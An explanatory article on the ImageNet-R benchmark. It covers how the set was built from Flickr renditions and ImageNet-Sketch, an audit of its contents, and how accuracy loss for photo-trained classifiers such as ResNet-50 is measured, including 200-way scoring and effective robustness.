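# ImageNet-R and why classifiers trained on photographs fail on drawings, paintings and other renditions

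## What is a photo-trained classifier, and why test it on drawings?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "strawberry", "lighthouse" or "goldfish". Researchers usually train one on a large collection of labelled images, and for years the standard collection has been ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. Classifiers trained on it do well on new photographs but much worse on cartoons, oil paintings, tattoos and plush toys of the same objects, though people can easily name what these show. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 such pictures, to measure this failure.

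The "R" stands for renditions, which are depictions of an object in a medium or style other than an ordinary photograph of the real thing. The line between natural images and renditions is not sharp. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separates them by texture. Natural images keep their fine-grained textures, renditions have flat or simplified ones, and collages and other mixtures count as ambiguous. A photograph of a plush elephant is hard to classify because every thread is visible, but the toy is not a real elephant, and ImageNet-R counts the image as a rendition.

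A photo-trained classifier, then, is an image classifier whose training set consists almost entirely of photographs.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers. A typical classifier takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. It passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

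Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program runs a batch of labelled images through the layers and turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

It then computes a loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, changes each weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. It usually goes through the whole training set many times.

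This procedure doesn't specify what a strawberry is, so any pattern that separates the strawberry photographs from the rest will lower the loss, whether it's the outline, the red colour, the pitted surface or the bowl that strawberries often sit in.

Researchers usually measure a classifier by its top-1 error, the share of test images whose highest-scoring class is wrong. Accuracy is 100% minus top-1 error. With 1,000 equally common classes, guessing without seeing the image gives a top-1 error of 99.9%.

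Three models appear often in work on renditions. The usual baseline is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers and 25.5 million weights. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to local patterns such as edges, and its later layers combine these over larger areas.

The vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then use an operation called attention, which can update each patch's numbers using those of every other patch. The model can learn from the same labelled photographs as a ResNet.

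CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for text, and both produce vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. OpenAI trained the two networks together on captioned images from the web, adjusting the weights so that each image's vector points in a direction more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. To classify an image, a user writes one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a strawberry" or "a photo of a lighthouse", and CLIP chooses the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image's vector. CLIP is not a photo-trained classifier, because its training images include renditions.

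### ImageNet and its photos-only rule

*Large Scale Visual Recognition* (Deng, 2012) describes how Deng and his colleagues at Princeton built ImageNet. They took their categories from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. By autumn 2011 they had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Most later work uses ImageNet-1K, a selection of 1,000 classes with about 1.28 million training images.

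The team collected the images by querying search engines with the WordNet synonyms for each category and with their translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check the candidates. Each worker saw a set of images beside the category's definition and clicked on those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes varied by category because "Burmese cat" needed more agreement than "cat". Deng reported that 99.7% of the labels were correct in a separate check of sampled categories.

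Workers in this process confirmed or rejected a single label that the search query had already proposed, rather than choosing among classes (*From ImageNet to Image Classification*, 2020). A search for "lighthouse" returns lighthouses in any medium, so the instructions on the task page were the main barrier against drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the instruction as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", citing Deng's thesis. Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the ImageNet test set from scratch for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), reproduce the original task page beside their own. Both pages tell workers to leave out drawings and paintings.

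Renditions are rare in ImageNet-1K by design, but some got past the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that a handful of classes already contained many renditions, and their example is "triceratops", an animal that died out long before photography. Deng's 99.7% doesn't show that the images were photographs, because it measures only whether the labels were correct.

The same procedure produced ImageNet's training images and the validation images on which researchers usually report accuracy. A high score on the ordinary test therefore measures accuracy on photographs and doesn't directly measure accuracy on drawings. Researchers call a systematic difference between a model's training and test images a distribution shift. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) lists several of the shifted test sets they have built for ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection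 process as closely as possible, ImageNet-A gathers images that a ResNet-50 most often misclassifies, and ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R change the medium.

Even the mildest of these shifts lowers accuracy. A wide range of models scored 11 to 14% lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test, though a later analysis attributed most of that drop to statistical bias in how the new set was built and put the remainder at 3.6%. Accuracy can also fall sharply when all the images are photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise types of business from Google StreetView pictures of storefronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Its error rate was 27.2% on new pictures from those countries, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 56.7% on pictures from France.

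### How people manage with line drawings

Drawings are a natural test because people recognise them with little difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues base this point on experiments that the psychologists Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju published in 1988, and Biederman (1987) describes the design. Participants saw slides of common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds. Each object was shown either as a professional colour photograph or as a simplified line drawing of only its main parts. In three of the experiments participants named the object, and in the fourth they said whether it matched a given name.

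Overall, participants performed about equally well on the two versions. They responded to the photographs 11 milliseconds faster on average, but with a 3.9% higher error rate.

Biederman and Ju also compared objects whose colour helps identify them, such as bananas, with objects that can be any colour, such as chairs. If people used colour to name objects, photographs should have helped more with the first group than with the second, but they did not. In a related experiment, Biederman, Ju and a third colleague removed parts from line drawings of 36 objects and showed each drawing for 100 milliseconds. For complex objects, which need six or nine parts to look complete, participants were still almost 90% accurate with three or four parts present.

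Biederman had a stake in this result, because his theory held that people recognise an object by matching a few simple volumes, such as bricks and cylinders, which they recover from its edges. He also cautioned that the result probably holds only where edges have high contrast, and that colour or texture may well help where edges are hard to find. Other experiments do find that surface detail helps. *Examining the influence of picture format on children’s naming responses* describes one study of adults in which correct colour and photographic detail both made naming faster and more accurate, and another in which naming times fell steadily from line drawings to grey photographs to colour ones. *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* reports that a drawing's line width and contrast also change how fast people name it. Together, these results suggest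 that surface detail helps people somewhat, but that they can do without most of it.

People seem not to need practice to recognise drawings. This partly answers the objection that it is unfair to compare adults, who have looked at drawings all their lives, with a photo-trained classifier, which has had almost none to learn from. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* cites evidence that people can recognise line drawings without any previous experience of them, and that infants can do so a few months after birth. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite studies of chimpanzees. However, this evidence covers only line drawings, not the origami or video-game graphics that ImageNet-R also contains and with which adults may have had plenty of practice.

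Still, the line drawings alone make the test informative. If a person can name an object from its outline, the outline contains enough information to identify it. A classifier that fails on the drawing either never learned to use that information or came to depend on something the drawing lacks.

### The cross-depiction problem in 2015

Researchers knew of this failure before ImageNet-R as the "cross-depiction problem", the difficulty of recognising an object regardless of whether it is photographed, painted or drawn. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (Cai, Corradi and colleagues, 2015) reports the broadest comparison of the time. Most of the methods it tested have since fallen out of use, and its deep network was AlexNet, which dates from 2012. But its design separates the difficulty of art itself from the mismatch between training on photographs and testing on art, which are easy to confuse.

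Their dataset, Photo-Art-50, has 50 object classes with 90 to 138 images each, about half photographs and half artwork. The group found the artwork by searching for phrases such as "horse cartoon" and "horse child drawing". For every method, they trained on 30 images per class, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives the percentage of images each method classified correctly.

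| Method | Train on photos, test on photos | Train on photos, test on art | Train on art, test on art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (SIFT features) | 84 | 44 | 74 |
| Fisher vectors | 87 | 47 | 77 |
| Deformable parts model | 88 | 68 | 83 |
| Multi-labelled graph | 85 | 83 | 89 |
| Convolutional network | 97 | 73 | 89 |

The bag-of-words method describes small regions of an image by the directions of their edges, sorts them into 1,000 typical "visual words" and counts them, recording only roughly where each one was. Fisher vectors refine this method. The deformable parts model uses a template of the whole object and eight parts, and penalizes parts that are far from their expected places. The graph model records the distances between all pairs of its eight parts and keeps two descriptions of how each part may look. For the convolutional network, the group took an AlexNet already trained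 on ImageNet photographs and fitted a simple classifier to the values it computed internally for each image.

The network was the best method on photographs, but it lost 24 points when tested on art, while the bag of words lost 40. After training on art, the network reached 89% on art, so most of its loss came from the mismatch between training and test images, not from art being harder to classify. When trained on both photographs and art, it scored 96% on photographs and 87% on art, a large gain on art with only a small loss on photographs. These figures may understate the benefit of training on art, since AlexNet's own weights were learned from photographs in every condition.

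Cai and colleagues concluded instead that methods that model how parts are arranged hold up better. The table partly supports this. The graph model lost only two points, but some of the same researchers had designed it for this problem. It also held up less well when it had to locate the objects as well as name them, with its average precision falling from 89 on photographs to 71 on art.

General-purpose remedies did not help much. Domain adaptation, a family of techniques for adapting a classifier from one kind of image to another, had worked for photographs from different cameras. On the artworks, a plain linear classifier trained on photographs got 36% right, and the adapted versions got 29% to 32%. The exception was a parts model that retrained itself on the artworks it had matched most confidently, which raised its accuracy from 68% to 78%.

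As a rough explanation, the group reduced the raw pixels of every image to four numbers and compared the average picture of each class in each medium. In 67% of the comparisons, a class was farther from the same class in the other medium than from a different class in the same medium. By this measure, a photographed horse was usually closer to some other photographed object than to a painted horse. Four numbers from raw pixels are very different from what a deep network computes, so this result helps explain why the task is hard in general more than why AlexNet failed.

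Researchers also could not use Photo-Art-50 to test an ImageNet classifier without modifying it. Its 50 classes came from another dataset, so the group had to fit a new classifier using 30 examples of each class. Testing an already trained ResNet-50 on drawings requires far more renditions, and they must depict ImageNet's own classes.

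## How was ImageNet-R built, and what does it contain?

ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, an average of 150 per class. All 200 of its classes come from ImageNet-1K, so researchers can test an existing ImageNet classifier on it without further training. It has no training images of its own. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021), one of its builders, lists the ordinary ImageNet training set as its training data.

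### The choice of 200 classes

Hendrycks and colleagues left out the other 800 classes for several reasons. Some things rarely appear in art, and renditions of strawberries were easier to find than renditions of radiators. Another problem was that ImageNet already contained many renditions of a few classes, such as triceratops, which is not among the 200.

Another reason was that renditions of similar classes are hard to label. ImageNet-1K distinguishes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and few people could tell a cartoon of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier. The group also wanted a classifier's mistakes to be egregious. If the classes are very different, a wrong answer is a clear error, such as calling a flamingo a fire engine, rather than a near miss.

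The final list achieves this only in part. The supplement by Hendrycks and colleagues names all 200 classes, of which 112 are animals, including 31 dog breeds. The list drops Norwich and Norfolk terriers but includes both the toy poodle and the standard poodle, which differ mainly in size, and a cartoon seldom shows how big a dog is. It also includes both the whippet and the Italian greyhound. Many people would therefore make some of the same errors that classifiers make on ImageNet-R. Most of the other 88 classes are manufactured objects, such as accordions, school buses and guillotines, and 19 are foods or drinks. Mistakes among these 88 classes are usually as serious as the group intended.

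### From a Flickr search to a test image

The group collected its images mainly from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, by searching for a class name together with a style term, such as "lighthouse cartoon". The style terms included "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "paintings", "plush objects", "sculptures", "tattoos" and "video game".

A search like this returns many images that show a real lighthouse or no lighthouse at all. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk therefore selected the true renditions of each class, using a modified version of the task page that Recht and colleagues had made for ImageNet-V2. Graduate students then checked the selected images and removed any that had a wrong label or showed more than one of the classes.

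The second check should give ImageNet-R fewer of the labelling problems found in the ordinary ImageNet test, where a classifier can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) lists problems that earlier studies had found in that test, including images that need more than one label but have only one, and arbitrary distinctions between classes. However, Hendrycks and colleagues give no error rate for ImageNet-R's labels.

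The workers knew which object they were looking for, as ImageNet's workers had. Their choices show that people accept an image as a lighthouse when given the word, which is easier than naming the object unprompted. The researchers did not measure how often people would name the images correctly. Being given the word hardly matters for lighthouses, but it might matter a good deal for a cartoon Weimaraner (a grey hunting dog), so the claim that people can easily name what ImageNet-R shows is safest for classes that aren't breeds.

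### The drawings from ImageNet-Sketch

Part of ImageNet-R came from ImageNet-Sketch, a test set that Haohan Wang and colleagues released in 2019, rather than from these searches. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 images, about 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *LEVI* (2024), which presents a method for adapting trained models to new data, describes them as black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-R covers a fifth of those classes, but in many media rather than roughly one.

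Hendrycks and colleagues reused the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, except for drawings that were mirror images of others in the set, completely black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class, for which ImageNet-Sketch had the wrong images. ImageNet-R still has a pirate ship class, but its images come from elsewhere.

The group did not report how many drawings it kept. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings per class, or roughly 10,000 across the other 199 classes, so up to a third of ImageNet-R could come from there. Many researchers report results on both sets, but good results on both are less independent than they seem because the sets share some images.

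The overlap can also spoil an experiment. In one experiment in *LEVI*, a model is trained further on ImageNet-Sketch and then is tested on ImageNet-R as a different distribution. Unless the experimenters first remove the shared drawings, the test may include images the model has already trained on.

### The mistaken claim about ResNet-50

The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, wrongly says that ImageNet-R's makers built it by "keeping only those images that ResNet-50 models fail to correctly classify". That would have been a serious flaw, because ResNet-50 would then score close to zero by construction, and we could learn nothing about renditions from its low score. Other models would also look better than ResNet-50 simply because nobody had picked the images to make them fail.

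Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such filter, and their results rule one out, since ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly. The phrase almost certainly comes from the TensorFlow catalogue's entry for ImageNet-A, where it is part of a complete sentence. In the ImageNet-R entry, it follows a full stop and starts with a lower-case letter, as if someone had copied the older entry and not deleted all of it.

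The description is correct for ImageNet-A. Its makers, several of whom later worked on ImageNet-R, downloaded photographs from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and removed the ones that their ResNet-50 models classified correctly. ResNet-50 gets 2.2% of ImageNet-A right, according to the supplement by Hendrycks and colleagues. The gap between that and its 36.1% on ImageNet-R is about what one would expect between a set filtered against ResNet-50 and one that wasn't.

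### Fifteen styles, loosely labelled

Each image in ImageNet-R has a style label as well as a class label. *Vision-Flan* (2024), a collection of training tasks for models that handle both images and text, lists fifteen: art, cartoon, deviantart, embroidery, graffiti, graphic, misc, origami, painting, sculpture, sketch, sticker, tattoo, toy and videogame. (One of its tasks is to name the style of an ImageNet-R image, so a model trained on *Vision-Flan* has seen part of the test set.)

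The fifteen labels overlap, and not all of them name a medium. A painting is also art, DeviantArt is a website where artists post work of every kind, and "misc" could be anything. The labels seem to reflect how someone found each image more than a judgement of what it is. *Pic2Word* (2023) used only cartoon, origami, toy and sculpture for an image-search experiment, citing noise in the labels.

Still, the style labels carry some information. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) grouped the ImageNet-R images by the values that several trained networks computed for them, then compared the groups with their object and style labels. With every ResNet-50, the better the groups matched the object classes, the worse they matched the styles. The groups from two vision transformers trained without labels, MoCo-v3 and DINO, matched both. If the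 style labels were mostly wrong, no grouping would match them well.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not publish the number of images per style, but *Pic2Word* allows a rough estimate of the combined total for cartoons, origami, toys and sculptures. It searched 16,983 images, made up of those four styles from ImageNet-R and ordinary ImageNet photographs. If the photographs were the 10,000 validation images of the same 200 classes, the four styles together have about 7,000 images, or 23% of ImageNet-R.

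The proportions matter because some styles are harder than others. *Beyond calibration* (2022) compares images on which a network was equally confident. The network was right more often than average on those labelled "deviantart", "sketch" or "art", and less often on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos. A single ImageNet-R score averages over these styles, with weights that depend largely on which images were available on Flickr. The same classifier could get a noticeably different score if the set had more embroidery and fewer sketches.

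### Photographs of made things

ImageNet-R includes photographs of physical renditions, so its contents are only partly non-photographic. A plush toy, a bronze sculpture or a piece of embroidery usually gets onto Flickr because someone photographed it, often with ordinary lighting, shadows and a real room in the background. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* includes photographs of food art in its description of the set.

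These photographs pose a different problem from line drawings, which have hardly any surface texture. A photograph of a knitted flamingo has as much texture as any image in ImageNet, but the texture is that of wool instead of feathers. The proportions may also have changed, since toymakers tend to enlarge heads and eyes. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the renditions have textures and local image statistics unlike those of ImageNet. This is clearly true of the drawings but less clearly true of photographed toys, because ImageNet also contains many photographs of fabric and plastic under other labels. The overall score on ImageNet-R does not separate drawings from photographed objects.

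### An audit of the contents

Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked the contents of ImageNet-R for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They wanted to know how much CLIP's success on renditions depends on renditions in its training data, so they needed test sets without images of the wrong kind, which are a form of what they call domain contamination. They labelled 1,000 images from each of twelve test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous.

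Their basic criterion was the texture rule from the previous section, but they needed further rules for the hard cases, and these affect ImageNet-R more than most sets:

- A grainy or blurred photograph is natural if its texture survives, and so is a high-quality computer render.
- A stylised object is a rendition if it lies on a plain or common background, such as a wall or a bedsheet.
- A sculpture with real objects around it is ambiguous, and so is a tattoo where much of the hand or back is visible.

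Under these rules, a sharp photograph of a toy on a bed can count as a rendition. The label depends partly on the background, not only on texture. So even if few images in ImageNet-R count as natural, many could still be photographs.

The group also trained two classifiers on hand-labelled web images, one to detect natural images and one to detect renditions, and ran them on the complete test sets. It counted an image as ambiguous if the two classifiers disagreed. The table gives the results as percentages. At the strict thresholds, 98% of the images each classifier picked out in a validation set were correctly identified.

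| Test set | How labelled | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | By hand (1,000 images) | 2.2 | 85.9 | 11.9 |
| ImageNet-R | Classifiers, default thresholds | 9.8 | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Classifiers, strict thresholds | 3.6 | 52.8 | 43.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | By hand (1,000 images) | 4.9 | 93.7 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Classifiers, default thresholds | 3.7 | 85.3 | 11.0 |
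| ImageNet validation | By hand (1,000 images) | 93.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet validation | Classifiers, default thresholds | 89.1 | 1.2 | 9.7 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated the share of natural images in ImageNet-R with classifiers and with hand labels. The classifiers gave 9.8%, more than four times the share from the hand labels. Based on the classifiers' figure, they list ImageNet-R among the test sets with considerable contamination, meaning that at least 5% of the images are of the opposite kind. By their hand labels, the share is well under 5%.

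The hand labels are probably more accurate than the classifiers, which the group tuned on a validation set where a third of the images were natural. If only about 2% of ImageNet-R is natural, even a small false-positive rate on the other 98% will produce more false positives than true positives. If the hand count is right, about 660 of the 30,000 images are natural, but the classifiers flag about 2,900, so roughly three out of four flagged images would be mistakes.

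But the hand count may be too low. A rough classifier first proposed a label for each image, and an annotator then reviewed the images 25 at a time and changed the labels that looked wrong. The group had trained the classifier to tell the photographic test sets from the rendition test sets, including ImageNet-R, so it probably tended to call any ImageNet-R image a rendition, whatever it showed. A hurried annotator may have left some of those labels unchanged when they were wrong. One annotator labelled 750 to 1,000 of the web images an hour, or about one every four or five seconds. Two more annotators later relabelled 3,000 of the web images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label on 93%. This is reassuring about the labelling rules, but all the annotators were authors of the paper and the check did not include ImageNet-R.

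This uncertainty has a limited effect on ImageNet-R's main result. In the worst case, ResNet-50 classifies every natural image in the set correctly. Its accuracy on the rest would then be 34.7% instead of 36.1% if 2.2% of the images are natural, and about 29% if 9.8% are. In both cases the natural images raise ResNet-50's measured accuracy, so they can't explain why it does badly on renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also released a cleaned ImageNet-R, which keeps only the images that their rendition classifier accepts at its strict threshold. It has 15,847 images, almost all of them renditions, and still covers all 200 classes. However, the cleaning removed 47% of the original set, though judging by the hand labels only about 14% was natural or ambiguous. At that threshold, the classifier finds just 60% of the renditions that the annotators had marked in ImageNet-R, so the other 40%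 were removed along with the photographs. The lost renditions are unlikely to be a random selection, since a strict threshold excludes those that look least like typical drawings. Photographed toys and sculptures are likely candidates, but the group did not report which styles were lost.

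## How much accuracy is lost, and how should the loss be measured?

The usual baseline is a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it correctly classifies 92.1% of ImageNet-200, which consists of the ordinary ImageNet test images for the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, but only 36.1% of ImageNet-R. The loss is 56.0 points, or about three-fifths of the original accuracy. With about 10,000 images in one set and 30,000 in the other, the sampling error is roughly half a point on each figure, so chance explains very little of the loss.

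### Why both tests need the same classes

ResNet-50's error is 63.9% on ImageNet-R and 23.9% on the full ImageNet test, which has all 1,000 classes. The difference of 40.0 points understates the loss caused by the change of medium. The full test is harder than ImageNet-200, although both consist of photographs, because it includes many easily confused classes that ImageNet-R leaves out. Measuring the effect of the medium requires comparing error on the same classes.

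Comparing accuracies measured on different sets of classes can even make the loss look like a gain. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) lists a large CLIP model with 76.2% accuracy on the full ImageNet test and 87.7% on ImageNet-R. These figures can't show whether CLIP recognises drawings better than photographs, because the first covers 1,000 classes and the second covers 200 that are mostly easy to tell apart.

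### Choosing among 200 classes or 1,000

A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K gives every image 1,000 scores, one per class, but ImageNet-R uses only 200 of those classes. In 1,000-way scoring, the classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. In 200-way scoring, the researcher first discards the scores of the other 800 classes. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) describes this procedure for ImageNet-A, which also has 200 classes.

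Suppose a classifier sees a cartoon of a lighthouse. The scores below are invented, and all the other classes score too low to matter.

| Class | In ImageNet-R? | Score | Probability, all classes | Probability, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic book | No | 8 | 70.5% | discarded |
| Lighthouse | Yes | 7 | 26.0% | 88.1% |
| Castle | Yes | 5 | 3.5% | 11.9% |

With all 1,000 classes, the classifier answers "comic book", which counts as an error, but with only 200 classes the same scores give "lighthouse", which is correct. Restricting the classes can never make a correct answer wrong, because a class that scores higher than 999 others also scores higher than the 199 that remain. Accuracy with 200 classes is always at least as high as accuracy with 1,000.

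Restricting the classifier to ImageNet-R's 200 classes makes a large difference to measured accuracy. *Beyond calibration* mentions no such restriction, and its accuracies are much lower than those from researchers who seem to have used one. For ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, it reports 25.1%, while Hendrycks and colleagues report an error rate that implies 37.7%. For AlexNet, it reports 12.6%, against 21.8% in the table by Feuer and colleagues. Slightly different weights could explain only a little of these gaps of 9 to 13 points.

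Hendrycks and colleagues don't explicitly say which rule they used, but their figures fit 200-way scoring. Researchers can easily apply 1,000-way scoring by accident, because the TensorFlow version of ImageNet-R numbers its labels from 0 to 999, as ImageNet does. A program that compares the highest-scoring class with the label therefore picks from all 1,000 classes.

Both rules can be defended. Scoring over all 1,000 classes is more realistic, because in ordinary use nobody tells a classifier that the answer is one of 200. But it also counts some reasonable answers as errors, such as "comic book" for a drawing of a lighthouse that may well come from one. Most importantly, two results should be compared only if they use the same rule.

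### How a narrower gap can hide a worse classifier

The generalisation gap is the error on ImageNet-R minus the error on ImageNet-200, in percentage points. It is a natural measure of how much accuracy is lost when the medium changes, but a classifier can have a small gap because it does badly on photographs. Every row of this table except the last comes from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Classifier | Error on ImageNet-200 (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Gap |
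|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 with attention layers (CBAM) | 7.0 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| Random guessing among 200 classes | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the classifier's loss, and then trains the classifier on the altered image. In this case each colour value could change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The method is meant to keep such small changes from causing errors, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs.

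Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training adds 17.2 points of error on photographs and 4.7 points on renditions. The gap between the two error rates shrinks by 12.5 points, even though the classifier is worse on both kinds of image. A small gap therefore doesn't imply good accuracy, since even random guessing has no gap.

CBAM, by contrast, lowers the error on photographs by 0.9 percentage points and on renditions by 0.7, so the gap widens by 0.2 even though the classifier is slightly better on both tests. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the wider gap, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

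Dividing the two accuracies can also make the worse classifier look better. Feuer and colleagues measure robustness as average accuracy on several shifted test sets divided by ordinary accuracy. If we similarly divide ImageNet-R accuracy by ImageNet-200 accuracy, the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 39% of its accuracy and the adversarially trained one, which is the worse classifier, keeps 42%.

### Effective robustness

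A fairer comparison is with other classifiers that do equally well on photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models. Of these, 78 were "standard" models, trained on ImageNet-1K without any special effort to make them robust. Among the standard models, accuracy on the ordinary test was a good predictor of accuracy on a shifted one. The group fitted a curve to this relationship and defined a model's effective robustness as its distance above or below the curve:

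ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is model f's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁(f)) is the accuracy on the shifted test that the curve predicts. A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however large the gap between its two accuracies.

The curve is a straight line after a change of scale. The logit of an accuracy x, written as a fraction, is

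logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

and the fitted line is

logit(β(x)) = a + b · logit(x)

where a and b are the numbers that best fit the standard models. The logit scale stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% accuracy raises the logit by 0.20, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, raises it by 0.75. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because straight lines fitted their data best on it.

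Two standard models are enough to estimate the curve roughly. In the table by Feuer and colleagues, AlexNet scores 56.5% on the full ImageNet test and 21.8% on ImageNet-R, and ResNet-34 scores 73.3% and 36.1%. In logits, these scores are 0.262 and −1.279 for AlexNet, and 1.010 and −0.572 for ResNet-34. The line through these two points has slope b = 0.945 and intercept a = −1.527. As a check, the same table includes a ResNet trained on only part of ImageNet, with an ImageNet accuracy of 36.7%. The line predicts 11.5% on ImageNet-R, and the model scored 11.3%.

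(This line uses ordinary accuracy over all 1,000 classes. That would spoil a simple subtraction, but here it only determines which models count as equally good on photographs. Taori and colleagues plotted their other results both ways to show that the choice didn't skew their conclusions.)

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 gets 53.8% on the full ImageNet test, and the logit of that accuracy is 0.152. The line predicts a logit of −1.527 + 0.945 × 0.152 = −1.383 on ImageNet-R, or 20.1% accuracy. The model's actual accuracy is 31.4%, so its effective robustness is about +11 points. It recognises renditions much better than a standard model with the same accuracy on photographs, but this is no reason to prefer it to the ordinary ResNet-50.

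For this reason Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to a given model:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

For this classifier, τ is 31.4 − 36.1 = −4.7 points. A useful method should make both τ and effective robustness positive. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which trains on distorted copies of the photographs, does so. It raises ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R to 46.8%, so τ is +10.7. Taori and colleagues put its effective robustness at +10.2, so their curve predicts about 36.6% for a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy.

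One adversarially trained network, with added layers that filter noise from its internal values, also passed both tests, with an effective robustness of +22.7 and a relative robustness of +5.7. The loss of accuracy on renditions in the earlier table is therefore a result for one model, and other versions of adversarial training can do better.

Small values of effective robustness deserve little weight because they depend on which standard models are chosen. For example, the two-model line above predicts 39% for the ordinary ResNet-50, which is itself a standard model but scores 36.1%.

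### Newer networks

Newer designs do better than ResNet-50 but still misclassify about half of ImageNet-R. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 52.0% accuracy for CPolyNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 40 million weights, and 51.1% for ConvFormer-B36, with 100 million. Both appear to have been trained only on ImageNet-1K. The figures probably come from scoring over 200 classes, because the best of the 15 networks in *Beyond calibration* reached only 30.1%, apparently when scored over 1,000. If so, CPolyNeXt-B is about 16 points more accurate than ResNet-50.

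However, Taori and colleagues measured 57.8% in 2020 for a network that used adversarial images in training, so 52.0% is not a record for a model without extra training data. The 2026 figures are for fairly small networks, and larger classifiers trained on photographs may well score higher.

### Accuracy by style and by class

There seems to be no published table of plain accuracy by style for ImageNet-R. *Beyond calibration* ranks styles by comparing only images of equal confidence, which can give a different order from plain accuracy. Suppose a network is right on 30% of its low-confidence answers and 80% of its high-confidence ones. If most sketches get low-confidence answers, 40% of them right, and most toys get high-confidence answers, 70% of them right, then sketches look better than average for their confidence level and toys look worse, although the network recognises a larger share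 of the toys.

The missing table would be easy to produce, because each image's file name starts with its style, as in "cartoon_0.jpg". *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) uses the file names to pick ten images per class, cycling through the styles to include as many as possible. This gives rare styles more weight than they have in the full set, so accuracy on such a sample isn't directly comparable with ResNet-50's 36.1%.

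There is also little evidence on individual classes. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) sorts classes by whether a network can recognise them from a limited set of spatial frequencies (coarse or fine patterns, which mostly correspond to texture). It compares the two groups' average accuracy on ImageNet-R and other test sets. This can test one explanation of the errors, but group averages don't show which of the 200 classes are hardest.

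Measurements inside the networks suggest that the problem is widespread. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) records which connections in a network carry unusually large values for images of each class. It then measures how much this pattern differs between classes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two patterns are identical. The average difference between classes fell from 0.227 on ImageNet to 0.078 on ImageNet-R in ResNet-50, and from 0.121 to 0.034 in a vision transformer. Both networks therefore distinguish less between renditions of different objects than between photographs of them.

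However, the first average covers all of ImageNet's classes, while the second covers only the 200 in ImageNet-R. Those 200 are easier to tell apart than most, so comparing the two averages probably understates the drop in accuracy. An average also can't show whether a few classes account for much of the drop.

### Confidence in wrong answers

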